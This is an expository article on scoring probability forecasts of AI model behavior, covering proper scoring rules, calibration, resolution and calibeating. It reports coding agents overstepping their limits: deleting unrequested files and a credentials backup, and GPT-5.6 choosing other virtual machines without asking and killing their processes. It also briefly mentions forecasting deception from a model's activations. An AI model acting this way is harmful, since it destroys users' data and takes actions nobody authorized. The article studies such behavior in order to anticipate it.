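# Scoring forecasts of a stronger AI model's behavior

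## What is being forecast, and by whom

A forecast of an AI model's behavior is a set of probabilities, written down before the model runs, for the things the model might do. Someone then runs the model, records what it did, and grades the probabilities against the record. Weather services have long checked their forecasts this way, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. The models here are language models, which are programs that produce text and can take actions when a developer connects them to a computer's tools. Developers keep replacing them with more able ones, so the forecaster may well be less able than the model. Such a forecaster can give vague probabilities that never turn out wrong, so the grading needs as much care as the forecasting.

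A coding agent is a language model with permission to read, edit and delete files on a user's machine. One everyday forecasting question is whether such an agent, told to tidy up a folder, will ask before it deletes a file that the user never mentioned. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a folder of five files: two pieces of trash, two project files, and an old backup with the only copy of the credentials for a live system. A cautious agent deletes the trash and asks about the rest. Three of the four agent products in the test destroyed the backup.

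### The parts of a study

The target is the AI model whose behavior the forecast concerns. The forecast has to specify the software around the model and its permission settings as well as its name, because the same model can behave differently in different products. Qu and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 inside several agent products, and it overstepped its instructions in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product. The lowest rate came from OpenHands, which stops to ask the user before continuing. A probability for "Claude Sonnet 4.6" alone therefore can't be checked.

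The forecaster is the person or model that states the probabilities. It can be a human, another model (cross-prediction), or the target itself (self-prediction). A statistic, such as the average behavior of other models, can also serve as the forecast. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared several of these on the same questions. They asked each model how often it would do something, asked it the same about "capable AI agents in general", had a fixed outside analyst model predict its behavior, and averaged the other models' predictions about themselves. If a model's answers about AI agents in general predict its behavior as well as its answers about itself do, it has shown no special knowledge of itself.

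Forecasters also differ in what they are allowed to see, and this probably causes more confusion between studies than anything else. The least informative input is a general description, such as that an agent will be asked to tidy a folder. A forecaster may also be given past behavior, for example that the agent deleted something without asking in 3 of its last 40 tidying jobs, or may be given the exact prompt and the list of files. The exact wording can matter a great deal. When Qu and colleagues removed only a paragraph that spelled out what the user had consented to, the overstepping rate of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent product, rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. A forecaster who saw only the description could not have told the two versions apart. Even the exact prompt leaves out what an agent discovers later in a long job.

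Some forecasters are given more than the input. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland, 2026), the forecaster also gets one complete run of the target, including the reasoning text that the target wrote before answering. Other researchers supply the target's explanation of its own answer. The most intrusive access is to the network's internals. In *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026), the forecaster takes the target's activations (the numbers its network computes) while the target processes the prompt, and uses them to forecast the activations that will accompany the answer, before the answer begins. A simple classifier then turns the forecast activations into a probability of, for instance, deception. For the coding agent, the forecast would be made after the agent has read the request and before it has issued any commands.

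Next comes the question. It may concern one run (will the agent ask this time?) or a rate (in what share of runs does it ask?). Language models usually act with some randomness, so the same prompt can lead to different runs, and rates are often the more sensible thing to forecast. Levy and colleagues give the cleanest formal version. One run of a target M on a prompt P produces reasoning R and a final answer A. A forecasting problem names a set of related prompts P′ and a statistic b(M, P, A), which describes how M's answers are distributed on those related prompts, given that it answered A on the original. The forecaster sees the single run (P, R, A) and must state b without running M again. They work with two such statistics:

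- Rerun consistency, where P′ is simply P, and b is the probability that a fresh run gives the same answer A.
- Counterfactual sensitivity, where P′ is P with one segment cut out, and b is how far the cut lowers the probability of A, on a scale from 0 to 1.

If the agent asked before deleting, rerun consistency is the chance that it would ask again on the same folder. A counterfactual forecast might predict how much less often the agent would ask if the request left out the clause "careful, some of this is important". Neither quantity can be observed directly, so Levy and colleagues estimate both by running the target ten times on each prompt, and they grade forecasts against those estimates.

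The observed outcome needs a rule fixed in advance. For file deletion, the rule is mechanical. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen et al., 2026) lists the files in a code repository before and after the run, and flags the run if an original file is missing and nobody asked for its removal. With OpenAI's GPT-5 in smolagents, an open-source agent framework, this happened in 24% of file-management tasks and in none of the code-writing tasks. The file list doesn't show whether the agent asked before deleting a file, so a person or another model has to read the log.

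### Why anyone wants such forecasts

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before knowing how it will behave with the public. Ordinary safety tests don't measure this. In the system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety document that accompanies a release), OpenAI notes that it built one set of tests around cases its existing models handled badly, and that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Such a test can show that a model does worse than its predecessor on difficult cases, but not how many users per hundred thousand will lose a file because of it.

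In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) forecast how often a model will misbehave after release. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the candidate model write the next reply. Automatic graders then measured the share of replies showing a given misbehavior, and that share is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the model is out, the same graders run on live traffic so that the two rates can be compared. For GPT-5.4, the researchers did this for 20 kinds of misbehavior and froze the forecasts before looking at the held-out live data. They had updated their method after the release, however, so these were not strictly forecasts in advance. They also compared their method with a baseline that predicts each misbehavior will be exactly as common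 as it was with the previous model.

The deletion case actually happened in July 2026. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI had simulated its use inside the company. The results suggested that the model would take actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5 would. In one simulated job, a user authorized the model to delete three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it picked three others without asking and killed the processes running on them. After the release, users reported missing files. The OECD's incident monitor lists the episode as *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026).

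OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), said most of the reports the company had investigated followed one pattern. The user had given the agent full access without a protective sandbox, and the model tried to redefine the variable that points to the user's home directory, then deleted the directory by mistake. So the simulation predicted the direction correctly. But a forecast of "more unwanted deletions" does not distinguish an agent that knowingly oversteps from one that makes a mistake, and a particular user cannot tell from it what to expect with their own settings.

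That user also has to make a forecast when deciding whether to switch on full access. Levy and colleagues argue that trust in an AI system depends on being able to anticipate what it will do on new inputs. They give the example of deciding, for a single input, whether to let the answer through, flag it, or send it to a person. A user may accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unrequested deletion for the sake of speed, but almost nobody would accept a 1 in 5 chance, at least on a machine with no backup.

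Researchers also use forecasts to test explanations of a model's behavior. An explanation can read well and still misdescribe what produced the answer. One way to check is to measure simulatability, meaning how accurately an observer can predict the model's outputs, with and without the explanation. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a separate predictor model receives the target's answer and explanation, then predicts how the target would answer an altered version of the question. The explanation is scored only on how much it improves the prediction. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar test with human participants alongside language models. If a coding agent explains that it removed a file "because it was temporary", the explanation is useful if it helps a reader predict which files the agent will remove next time.

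### Calibration, sharpness and resolution

People often confuse three qualities of probability forecasts: calibration, sharpness and resolution. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated set of forecasts, events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Sharpness is how concentrated the stated probabilities are, regardless of the outcomes, which for a yes-or-no question means how close they are to 0% or 100%. Resolution is how well a forecast sorts cases into groups whose outcome frequencies differ from the overall frequency. Some authors call it refinement or discrimination.

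Suppose an agent is about to do 100 tidying jobs. For each job, four forecasters state the probability that the agent will delete something without asking. It then does so in 20 of the jobs.

| Forecaster | Stated probability | Unasked deletions | Calibration | Sharpness | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 20% on all 100 jobs | 20 of 100 | perfect | low | none |
| Informed | 80% on 20 jobs, 5% on 80 | 16 of 20, 4 of 80 | perfect | high | high |
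| Bluffer | 80% on 20 jobs chosen by lot, 5% on 80 | 4 of 20, 16 of 80 | bad | high | none |
| Timid | 40% on Informed's 20 jobs, 30% on the other 80 | 16 of 20, 4 of 80 | bad | very low | high |

Bluffer's forecasts are exactly as sharp as Informed's, which is why sharpness alone earns no credit. Timid identifies the dangerous jobs but assigns the wrong probabilities. Anyone with a record of Timid's past forecasts can correct this by reading "40%" as 80% and "30%" as 5%. Constant's forecasts can't be corrected this way because they give every job the same probability.

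*Do you know what you know?*, on the website Understanding Uncertainty, has a quiz that puts this in plainer words. Players state their confidence in each answer and earn up to 25 points a question. Someone who averages 7 has lost 18 points, which the quiz might split into 11 for "not knowing" (lack of resolution) and 7 for "not knowing what you know" (poor calibration).

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, gave an extreme example of the gap between the two. Yudkowsky, who plays perhaps two games of chess a year, imagined having to assign probabilities to the next move of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. If Kasparov has 37 legal moves, Yudkowsky can give each a probability of 1/37. Kasparov will make exactly one of them, so one in 37 of these predictions comes true and the forecast is perfectly calibrated. But it contains no information about Kasparov,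 because anyone who can count legal moves could make the same forecast for a beginner in the same position.

The result depends on a lenient way of measuring calibration, which counts every option as a separate event. If a coin lands heads 99% of the time, a forecast of 50% heads and 50% tails passes, because one of the two sides always comes up, but a forecast of 49.9% heads and 50.1% tails fails badly. Graders of a yes-or-no question about an agent more often track a single event, such as "deleted without asking", and then a constant 50% forecast fails unless the agent does so half the time. In that setting, the easy calibrated forecast is Constant's 20%, which requires at least a record of past runs.

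A weak player need not stop at 1/37. Yudkowsky could say that Kasparov is likelier to open with the king's pawn than with the king's knight's pawn, and that he will not make a move that allows checkmate on the next turn. To show that calibrated forecasters can differ in what they know, Yudkowsky used a quiz of ten yes-or-no questions. One person gives every answer 90% and gets one wrong. Another gives every answer 80% and gets two wrong. Both are calibrated, but the first person's answers separate true from false better. (Ten questions would prove little in practice. Someone whose real success rate is 80% gets nine or more right about 38% of the time.)

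### What "stronger" means

Calling one chess player stronger than another predicts better results without specifying the moves that will produce them. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky compares Kasparov with an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". A weak player trying to guess either one's next move can only look for the best move they can see, so they make the same forecast for both. Anyone who could reliably predict a stronger player's moves would already play that well. But a weak player who believes Kasparov is the better player can still predict that he will win.

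Results depend on the task. A chess player's Elo rating is a single number computed from wins and losses, but a passage of fiction quoted in *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (apriiori, 2025) describes it as a summary of many small differences in skill. These differences vary with the kind of position and mostly, but not always, favor the same player. Language models are at least as uneven, and a model's strength can also vary with its settings. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports a curve showing how performance changes with the amount of thinking the model does, which a single score would have hidden.

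The capability gap is therefore how much more able the target is than the forecaster on a stated measure, such as a rating or a benchmark index. That measure may have little to do with the question being forecast. Qu and colleagues treat overstepping as a matter of authorization, distinct from capability. An agent can finish its task perfectly and still destroy something it had no permission to touch. Someone who could never write the agent's code might forecast quite well whether it will ask for permission first. Skill still matters, though, because a forecaster who had never heard of the home-directory variable would not have foreseen how GPT-5.6 came to delete people's files.

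The target is also sometimes weaker than the forecaster. Levy and colleagues mainly used OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, as the target, and the forecasters they tested on it included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both far more capable. Blandfort and Pawar use Claude Sonnet 4 as their outside analyst, and their targets range from Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model, to Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. An average over targets like these mixes forecasts of weaker models with forecasts of stronger ones.

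## How proper scoring rules grade a forecast

A scoring rule is a formula that takes a forecast and an outcome and returns a number. Written as a loss, S(f, i) is the penalty for stating the probabilities f when outcome i happens. A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so graders average over many forecasts. The choice of formula matters because forecasters respond to it, whether they are people competing for a prize or models in training. A badly chosen formula gives the best grades to forecasters who state something other than what they believe.

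In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed a score for weather forecasts that is now called the Brier score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit a 1956 paper by McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general requirement that a scoring rule be proper.

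Suppose the possible outcomes have true probabilities p. A forecaster who states f pays on average

S(f; p) = Σ pᵢ S(f, i),

where the sum runs over the outcomes. The rule is proper if S(p; p) ≤ S(f; p) for every p and every f, so that no statement has a lower expected loss than the true probabilities. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when f = p. A forecaster doesn't know p, of course, but the definition covers every p, including the one the forecaster believes in. Under a strictly proper rule, anyone who wants a low score should therefore state exactly what they believe. Some works, including Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write scores as rewards, which reverses the inequality and changes nothing else.

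### Two tempting rules that fail

The most obvious loss, called the linear score, is one minus the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, it equals the absolute difference between the stated probability of "yes" and the outcome, coded as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so mean absolute error is the average linear score.

Suppose a coding agent deletes something without asking in 20% of tidying jobs, and a forecaster knows this. If the forecaster states the probability f, the expected loss is 0.2(1 − f) + 0.8f = 0.2 + 0.6f. Stating the true 20% gives an expected loss of 0.32, while stating 0% gives 0.20, so the forecaster does best by declaring the deletion impossible. If the agent deleted files in 80% of jobs, the best statement would be 100%. Gneiting and Raftery write that the linear score encourages forecasters to overpredict whatever they already think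 is most likely. A model trained on this loss would learn to stop giving intermediate probabilities.

Plain accuracy has a different fault: it gives forecasts of 51% and 99% for the same outcome the same score, because it counts only how often the outcome the forecaster rated likelier happens. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, classify this way of counting errors as proper but not strictly proper. The honest probability scores as well as any other, but so does every probability on the same side of 50%.

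When a behavior is rare, accuracy barely separates good forecasts from bad ones. One agent may delete files in 1 job out of 1,000 and another in 400 out of 1,000, but the forecast that maximizes accuracy is "it won't" for both. In the 100 tidying jobs above, neither Constant nor Timid ever went above 50%, so both are right on 80 jobs, although only Timid's forecasts gave any indication of which jobs were dangerous.

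### Why the Brier and log scores are strictly proper

The Brier score squares the gap. On a yes-or-no question with outcome y (1 or 0), the loss is (f − y)². If the true probability is p, the expected loss is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

Both sides expand to f² − 2pf + p. The last term on the right doesn't contain f, so the forecaster controls only (f − p)², which is zero at f = p and positive everywhere else. The expected score is therefore lowest at f = p. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2011) gives the proof for any number of outcomes. With several outcomes, the score sums the squared gaps over all of them, and its expected value is Σ(fᵢ − pᵢ)² + 1 − Σpᵢ².

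Brier scores from different papers may be on different scales. In *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) use Brier's original sum of squared errors, which runs from 0 to 2, but they note that many people now report half of it. Machete divides the sum by the number of outcomes. A constant 50% forecast on yes-or-no questions therefore scores 0.5 with the original sum and 0.25 with either alternative. Below, scores for yes-or-no questions are on the 0-to-1 scale, and scores for questions with more options are on the 0-to-2 scale.

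The log score is −log₂ fᵢ, where fᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The unit is the bit. A forecaster pays one bit for having given the outcome 50%, two for 25%, and one more for each further halving. The expected loss splits in two:

−Σ pᵢ log₂ fᵢ = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ + Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/fᵢ).

Again only the last term involves f, and it remains to show that this term is never negative. For any positive x, ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = fᵢ/pᵢ and summing over the outcomes that can happen gives

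Σ pᵢ ln(fᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ Σ (fᵢ − pᵢ) ≤ 0,

because the true probabilities of those outcomes sum to 1 and the stated ones to at most 1. Turning the fraction over changes the sign, so the last term is at least zero, and it is exactly zero only if fᵢ = pᵢ throughout. (Going from natural logarithms to bits just divides everything by ln 2.)

### Entropy and divergence

In both proofs, the expected loss is the sum of two terms. The first, the entropy, depends only on the true probabilities and is the expected loss of a forecaster who states them. The second, the divergence, measures how far the forecast is from the truth and is the extra loss from stating something else. For the log score, these are Shannon's entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/fᵢ). For the Brier score on a yes-or-no question, they are p(1 − p) and (f − p)².

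Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, lists the entropy and divergence for several other rules. One is the spherical score, −fᵢ/√(Σfⱼ²), which divides the probability given to the outcome that occurred by the length of the forecast vector. Its entropy is −√(Σpⱼ²), and its divergence depends on the angle between the forecast and true probability vectors.

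There are infinitely many strictly proper rules. For each one, the entropy of a yes-or-no question, plotted against p from 0 to 1, is a strictly concave curve, meaning that it bends downward throughout, like an arch. Stating f selects the line that touches the arch at f, and the expected loss is the height of that line at the true p. The line lies above the arch everywhere except at the point of contact, so stating any f other than p gives a higher expected loss than stating p. Waghmare and Ziegel give the general theorem and its converse, that any strictly concave curve yields a strictly proper rule.

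A forecaster's expected log loss can't be lower than the entropy of the outcome. For an agent that deletes files at random in 20% of otherwise identical jobs, that minimum is 0.72 bits, and the minimum expected Brier score is 0.16. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) points out that if the true probabilities are all near 50%, even perfect forecasts have an expected Brier score close to 0.25. Answering 50% to every question also scores 0.25, so a forecaster with that score may know an erratic model's exact probabilities or may know nothing about a model that is in fact predictable.

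This makes it risky to compare scores across targets. If a developer's new model behaves more consistently than the old one, its entropy is lower, and a forecaster's score can improve without the forecaster gaining any insight. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Splitting an average score further into calibration and resolution, as described later, helps with this problem.

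### Scoring the 37 moves

Yudkowsky's forecast of Kasparov's next move gave each of 37 legal moves a probability of 1/37. Whichever move Kasparov plays, the forecast's log score is log₂ 37 = 5.21 bits, and its Brier score is (36/37)² for the move played plus 36 × (1/37)² for the others, or 0.973. In the comments on his post *expected creative surprises*, a reader called this example of calibration "facile" and asked whether calibration was supposed to mean low relative entropy, which is another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Calibration doesn't mean low divergence, but the divergence does measure how much information about Kasparov's move the uniform forecast lacks.

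Suppose a better-informed forecaster gives 40% to a favorite move in each position and spreads the other 60% evenly over the remaining 36 moves. Suppose this forecaster is also calibrated, so Kasparov plays the favorite 40% of the time and otherwise plays one of the remaining moves, each with equal chance. The expected log score is then 0.4 × 1.32 + 0.6 × 5.91 = 4.07 bits, and the expected Brier score is 0.83.

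The table adds two forecasters who pick the same favorite but overstate its probability, one giving it 80% and the other 100%. Lower scores are better in every column, including the spherical score, where the values are negative.

| Forecast | Log (bits) | Brier | Spherical | Linear | Top choice wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 1/37 each | 5.21 | 0.973 | −0.164 | 0.973 | 97% |
| 40% on the favorite (calibrated) | 4.07 | 0.830 | −0.412 | 0.830 | 60% |
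| 80% on the favorite | 4.62 | 0.994 | −0.404 | 0.677 | 60% |
| 100% on the favorite | infinite | 1.200 | −0.400 | 0.600 | 60% |

The three strictly proper rules rank the calibrated 40% forecast first. The linear score ranks it third and ranks first the forecaster who claims certainty and is wrong in three out of five positions. Accuracy is the same for the last three rows.

The calibrated forecaster beats the uniform one by an average of 1.14 bits per move, which is the divergence between the actual move probabilities and the uniform forecast. This means it gives the move played 2.2 times as much probability, as a geometric average, which compounds to a factor of about 2,600 over ten moves. But the gain is very uneven. When Kasparov plays something other than the favorite, which happens 60% of the time, the calibrated forecaster's penalty is 5.91 bits and the uniform forecaster's is 5.21.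 The calibrated forecaster therefore gets the worse grade on most single moves, and a test with a handful of moves could easily rank the two in the wrong order.

### Where the rules disagree

The first and third rows of the table are both imperfect forecasts, and the rules rank them differently. The log score puts the 80% forecaster ahead of the uniform one, while the Brier score puts the uniform forecaster slightly ahead. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) notes that strictly proper rules can rank forecasters differently when none is perfect, and Waghmare and Ziegel add that this holds even with infinite data. Propriety guarantees only that the true probabilities get the best expected score. When the target model is stronger than the forecasters, all of them will normally be wrong, so the grader has to decide which errors matter.

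Machete works out which of two forecasts each rule favors when both are equally far from the true probability. Suppose an agent asks before deleting in 80% of jobs, and two forecasters say 70% and 90%. Both are off by ten points, so their expected Brier scores are equal. Under the log score, the less certain forecaster's expected penalty is 0.037 bits above the entropy, and the more certain one's is 0.064 bits above it. The spherical score favors the more certain forecaster. The log score seems the right choice for a safety forecast, because it gives a worse score to someone who puts the risk of deleting without asking at 10% when it is 20% than to someone who puts it at 30%.

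A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens has an infinite log loss, and no amount of later success brings the average back down. On a yes-or-no question, the Brier score for the same mistake is 1, which is the worst possible score but finite. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), which studies human forecasters on the website Good Judgment Open, reports that forecasts of exactly 0 and 1 are "not uncommon" in its data. Someone who types 0% usually means "very unlikely", but the log score grades the forecast as a claim that the event is impossible.

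A grader can replace 0% with a small number. The penalty for a miss is then 6.6 bits if that number is 1%, and 19.9 bits if it is one in a million. With 100 questions and a single miss, that choice changes the forecaster's average by 0.13 bits, which could be more than the difference between two forecasters. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* describes any particular adjustment as hard to justify and uses the Brier score, as Good Judgment Open does. Metaculus, another forecasting site, uses the log score. For human forecasters who round to zero, the Brier score is the sensible default. The alternative is to announce a minimum in advance, say 1%, and reject anything lower. That keeps the log score finite, but it also removes any reason to distinguish between chances below the minimum.

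The Brier score and the log score sometimes lead to similar conclusions. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) compared statistical prediction methods on simulated data. The log score varied much more under some conditions because one method often made extreme predictions, but the conclusions about the methods were largely the same under both scores.

Rare misbehavior is where I would expect the choice to matter most.

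Suppose an agent makes an unrequested deletion in 1 run out of 1,000. One forecaster predicts that rate, and another predicts 1 in 100,000, understating the risk a hundredfold. The second forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.1% worse than the first's, and the expected log score is 46% worse. When a deletion happens, the two forecasters' Brier losses are 0.998 and 0.99998, and their log losses are 10.0 and 16.6 bits.

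The Brier score can even favor a forecast that the behavior never happens. Its divergence is the squared gap between the forecast and the true rate, so a forecast of zero beats any forecast above twice the true rate. For this agent, "never" would score better than "1 in 400". A gap of a fraction of a percentage point is unimportant for many decisions, though, so *The problem with the Brier score* goes too far when it concludes from examples like this that the score can't be trusted in general to pick the better of two forecasts.

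Gneiting and Raftery describe a result that shows which decisions those are. We can apply it to users who each have a threshold q and withhold full access from the agent if the stated chance of a deletion is above q. A needless refusal gives such a user a loss of q, and an unprevented deletion gives a loss of 1 − q. Averaging these losses over users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1 gives the Brier score, apart from a factor of two. Weighting each threshold by 1/(q(1 − q)) instead gives the log score. Under the Brier score, thresholds between 45% and 55% carry eleven times the weight of those between 0.1% and 1%, whereas under the log score the lower range carries nearly six times the weight of the middle range.

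The log score is better suited to forecasts of rare misbehavior, because someone deciding whether to run an agent on a machine with no backup has a threshold in the low band. Any minimum probability must then be far below the rates in question, since a 1% minimum would give the two forecasters above the same score. The grader also needs many runs. In 1,000 runs of this agent, there is a 37% chance of no deletion, in which case the forecaster who said 1 in 100,000 gets the better score under either rule.

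The remaining difference is that the log score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that happened, a property called locality. Silva Filho and colleagues explain why the log score is still proper. Suppose an agent can ask, archive the file or delete it, with true probabilities of 80%, 20% and 0%. A forecast of 80%, 10% and 10% scores the same as the true probabilities when the agent asks, but one bit worse when it archives the file, so its average score is worse.

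The Brier score also depends on how the forecaster divided probability among the actions that didn't happen. Suppose two forecasts for the same three actions, with asking listed first, are 50%, 50% and 0%, and 48%, 26% and 26%. If the agent asks, the second forecast gets the better Brier score, 0.41 against 0.50, even though it gave asking a lower probability. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* calls some evaluations by nonlocal rules "unfortunate" and argues for the log score, the only strictly proper rule that is local. Benedetti (2010), in *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification*, also arrives at the log score by requiring locality, strict propriety and additivity together.

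Additivity is useful when the target makes one choice after another. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that the log scores of independent events add up to the log score of the forecaster's probability that all of them happen. An agent's steps depend on each other, but their log scores still add up this way if each forecast takes the earlier steps into account. Additivity and locality make the log score the natural choice for scoring forecasts of which chess move, command or other action a model will choose from a long list.

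Locality is a drawback when some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others. Gneiting and Raftery report that atmospheric scientists have argued for rules that give credit for near misses. Neither the log score nor the ordinary Brier score does so. If an agent deletes four files, a forecaster who expected three should score better than one who expected three hundred. The continuous ranked probability score gives credit for near misses by applying the Brier score to every yes-or-no question of the form "will the number be at most x?" and adding up the results.

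## Telling informative forecasts from merely calibrated ones

A Brier score of 0.18 can reflect different faults in a forecaster. The forecaster may be unable to tell one job from another, like Constant in the tidying example, or may sort the jobs well but assign them the wrong probabilities, like Timid.

Suppose a coding agent does 100 jobs and stops to ask the user for permission in 40 of them. Three forecasters state beforehand how likely it is to ask:

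- A says 40% every time.
- B says 70% on 50 jobs, and the agent asks in 35 of those. On the other 50 jobs B says 10%, and the agent asks in 5.
- C picks out the same two sets of jobs as B but says 95% and 5%.

### Splitting the score

Put all jobs with the same stated probability into one group. Group k contains a share wₖ of the jobs, the forecaster stated fₖ for them, and the agent asked in a fraction oₖ of them. By the identity that proved the Brier score proper, with oₖ in place of the true probability, the average score inside the group is

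(fₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ).

The last term is the variance of the outcomes within the group. Write ō for the overall frequency, here 40%. Because Σ wₖ(oₖ − ō)² = Σ wₖoₖ² − ō², the average of that variance over the groups is

Σ wₖoₖ(1 − oₖ) = ō − Σ wₖoₖ² = ō(1 − ō) − Σ wₖ(oₖ − ō)².

The whole score is therefore

Brier = Σ wₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² − Σ wₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō),

or miscalibration minus resolution plus uncertainty. Uncertainty depends only on how often the agent asked, so no forecaster can change it. Resolution depends on how the forecaster grouped the jobs and stays the same whatever numbers the groups carry. Miscalibration is the part that better numbers would remove.

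| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier | Log (bits) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.971 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.675 | 0 |
| C | 0.0325 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.1825 | 0.924 | 0.15 |

Bröcker shows that every strictly proper score splits the same way. Inside a group, the average loss is the entropy of oₖ plus the divergence of fₖ from oₖ. A forecaster who always stated ō would instead pay the entropy of oₖ plus the divergence of ō from oₖ. Over all the groups, that second total averages out to the entropy of ō, because the expected loss of a fixed forecast is linear in the true probabilities. Hence

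average score = entropy of ō − average divergence of ō from oₖ + average divergence of fₖ from oₖ.

For C's log score, this is 0.971 − 0.296 + 0.248, or 0.924 when calculated from the unrounded terms. C's overconfidence cancels 84% of what C gains by sorting the jobs, compared with 36% under the Brier score. Both scores rank C above A, but the margin is narrow under the log score. If C had said 96% and 4%, C's log score would have been 0.976, which would have ranked A above C. The Brier score would still have favored C, at 0.186.

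Bröcker also explains when such reversals can happen. One forecast is "sufficient" for another if a person who sees it could produce forecasts with the other's statistical record, adding random noise if needed. C's forecasts are sufficient for A's, since anyone can ignore C and say 40%. A sufficient forecast never has less resolution than the other under any strictly proper score, but its total score can be worse if it is miscalibrated.

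### How calibration error misleads

The last column of the table is the expected calibration error (ECE), a popular measure in machine learning. It is the average of |fₖ − oₖ| over the groups, weighted by group size. A scores better than C on this measure, even though C's forecasts, unlike A's, contain some information about the jobs. A and B both get a perfect score.

Choosing a recalibration method by its calibration error can make forecasts much worse. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, reexamined a 2022 comparison by Gupta and Ramdas of ways to recalibrate image classifiers. The method with the best calibration error in that comparison sorted the stated probabilities for each class into bins and replaced them with the observed frequencies, without making the results sum to one across classes. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, Resin found that this method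 cut the miscalibration term by more than 90% on average over seven classifiers, but the Brier score rose to 2.6 times its original value and accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%. The original comparison had reported neither accuracy nor a proper score, either of which would have revealed the problem.

### Calibration without knowledge

A at least had to know that the agent asks in 40% of jobs. A forecaster can do without even that.

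Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat forecasting as a game against Nature, which chooses the outcomes. A forecaster who may not randomize cannot guarantee calibration. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, illustrate this with weather in which it rains exactly when the forecast chance of rain is below 50%. Similarly, an agent that could read the forecasts might ask permission exactly when the stated chance of asking was below 50%. Forecasts below 50% would then be too low, and all others too high, by at least 50 percentage points.

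If the forecaster draws the number at random and the other side has to act before seeing the draw, the forecaster can stay calibrated. For yes-or-no events, the forecaster uses only round values, such as 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%, and records how often the event followed each one. The event can't follow "0%" less than 0% of the time or "100%" more than 100% of the time. So either some value matches its frequency, and the forecaster states it, or there are two neighboring values of which the lower has been too low and the higher too high. In that case the forecaster picks one of the two at random, favoring the one with the smaller gap between forecast and frequency.

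Say the agent has asked after 45% of the "30%" forecasts and after 30% of the "40%" forecasts. The gaps are 15 and 10 points, so the forecaster says 30% with probability 0.4 and 40% with probability 0.6. If the agent asks, the record of the "30%" group gets worse or that of the "40%" group gets better, depending on which forecast was given. If it doesn't ask, the effects are reversed. With these probabilities, the expected help and harm nearly cancel in both cases. The forecaster has made no prediction, and Foster and Hart call the procedure "backcasting" because it only repairs the past record.

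The guarantee is useful only after many forecasts. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, prove that a forecaster can keep the expected miscalibration term below δ² + m(ln t + 1)/t on yes-or-no questions, where t is the number of forecasts, m is the number of allowed values, and every probability is within δ of an allowed value. With the eleven round values, the bound is 0.62 after 100 forecasts, which is too high to be useful, and 0.014 after 10,000. On a short test, someone without knowledge would do better to copy A.

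A forecaster needs randomness only because this kind of calibration treats 69.9% and 70% as unrelated forecasts. Foster and Hart showed in 2021 that if the grader pools nearby values smoothly, a deterministic forecaster can stay calibrated, even when the other side sees every forecast before acting. They also suggest that the good calibration of election forecasters and of "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) is unsurprising because calibration is so easy to achieve. They don't claim that these forecasters consciously balance their errors.

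Calibration is still worth having, because it lets people use a forecast without studying the forecaster. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose purchasing team had learned to buy more than its old, uncalibrated sales model suggested. When the company switched to a more accurate and calibrated model, it lost money until the team adjusted. Similarly, a user who won't accept more than a 1% risk of an unwanted deletion can apply that limit directly to calibrated forecasts, but has to work out what "1%" means in uncalibrated ones.

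### Calibeating

Since anyone can achieve calibration, *Calibeating* argues for testing expertise with the Brier score, which also rewards resolution.

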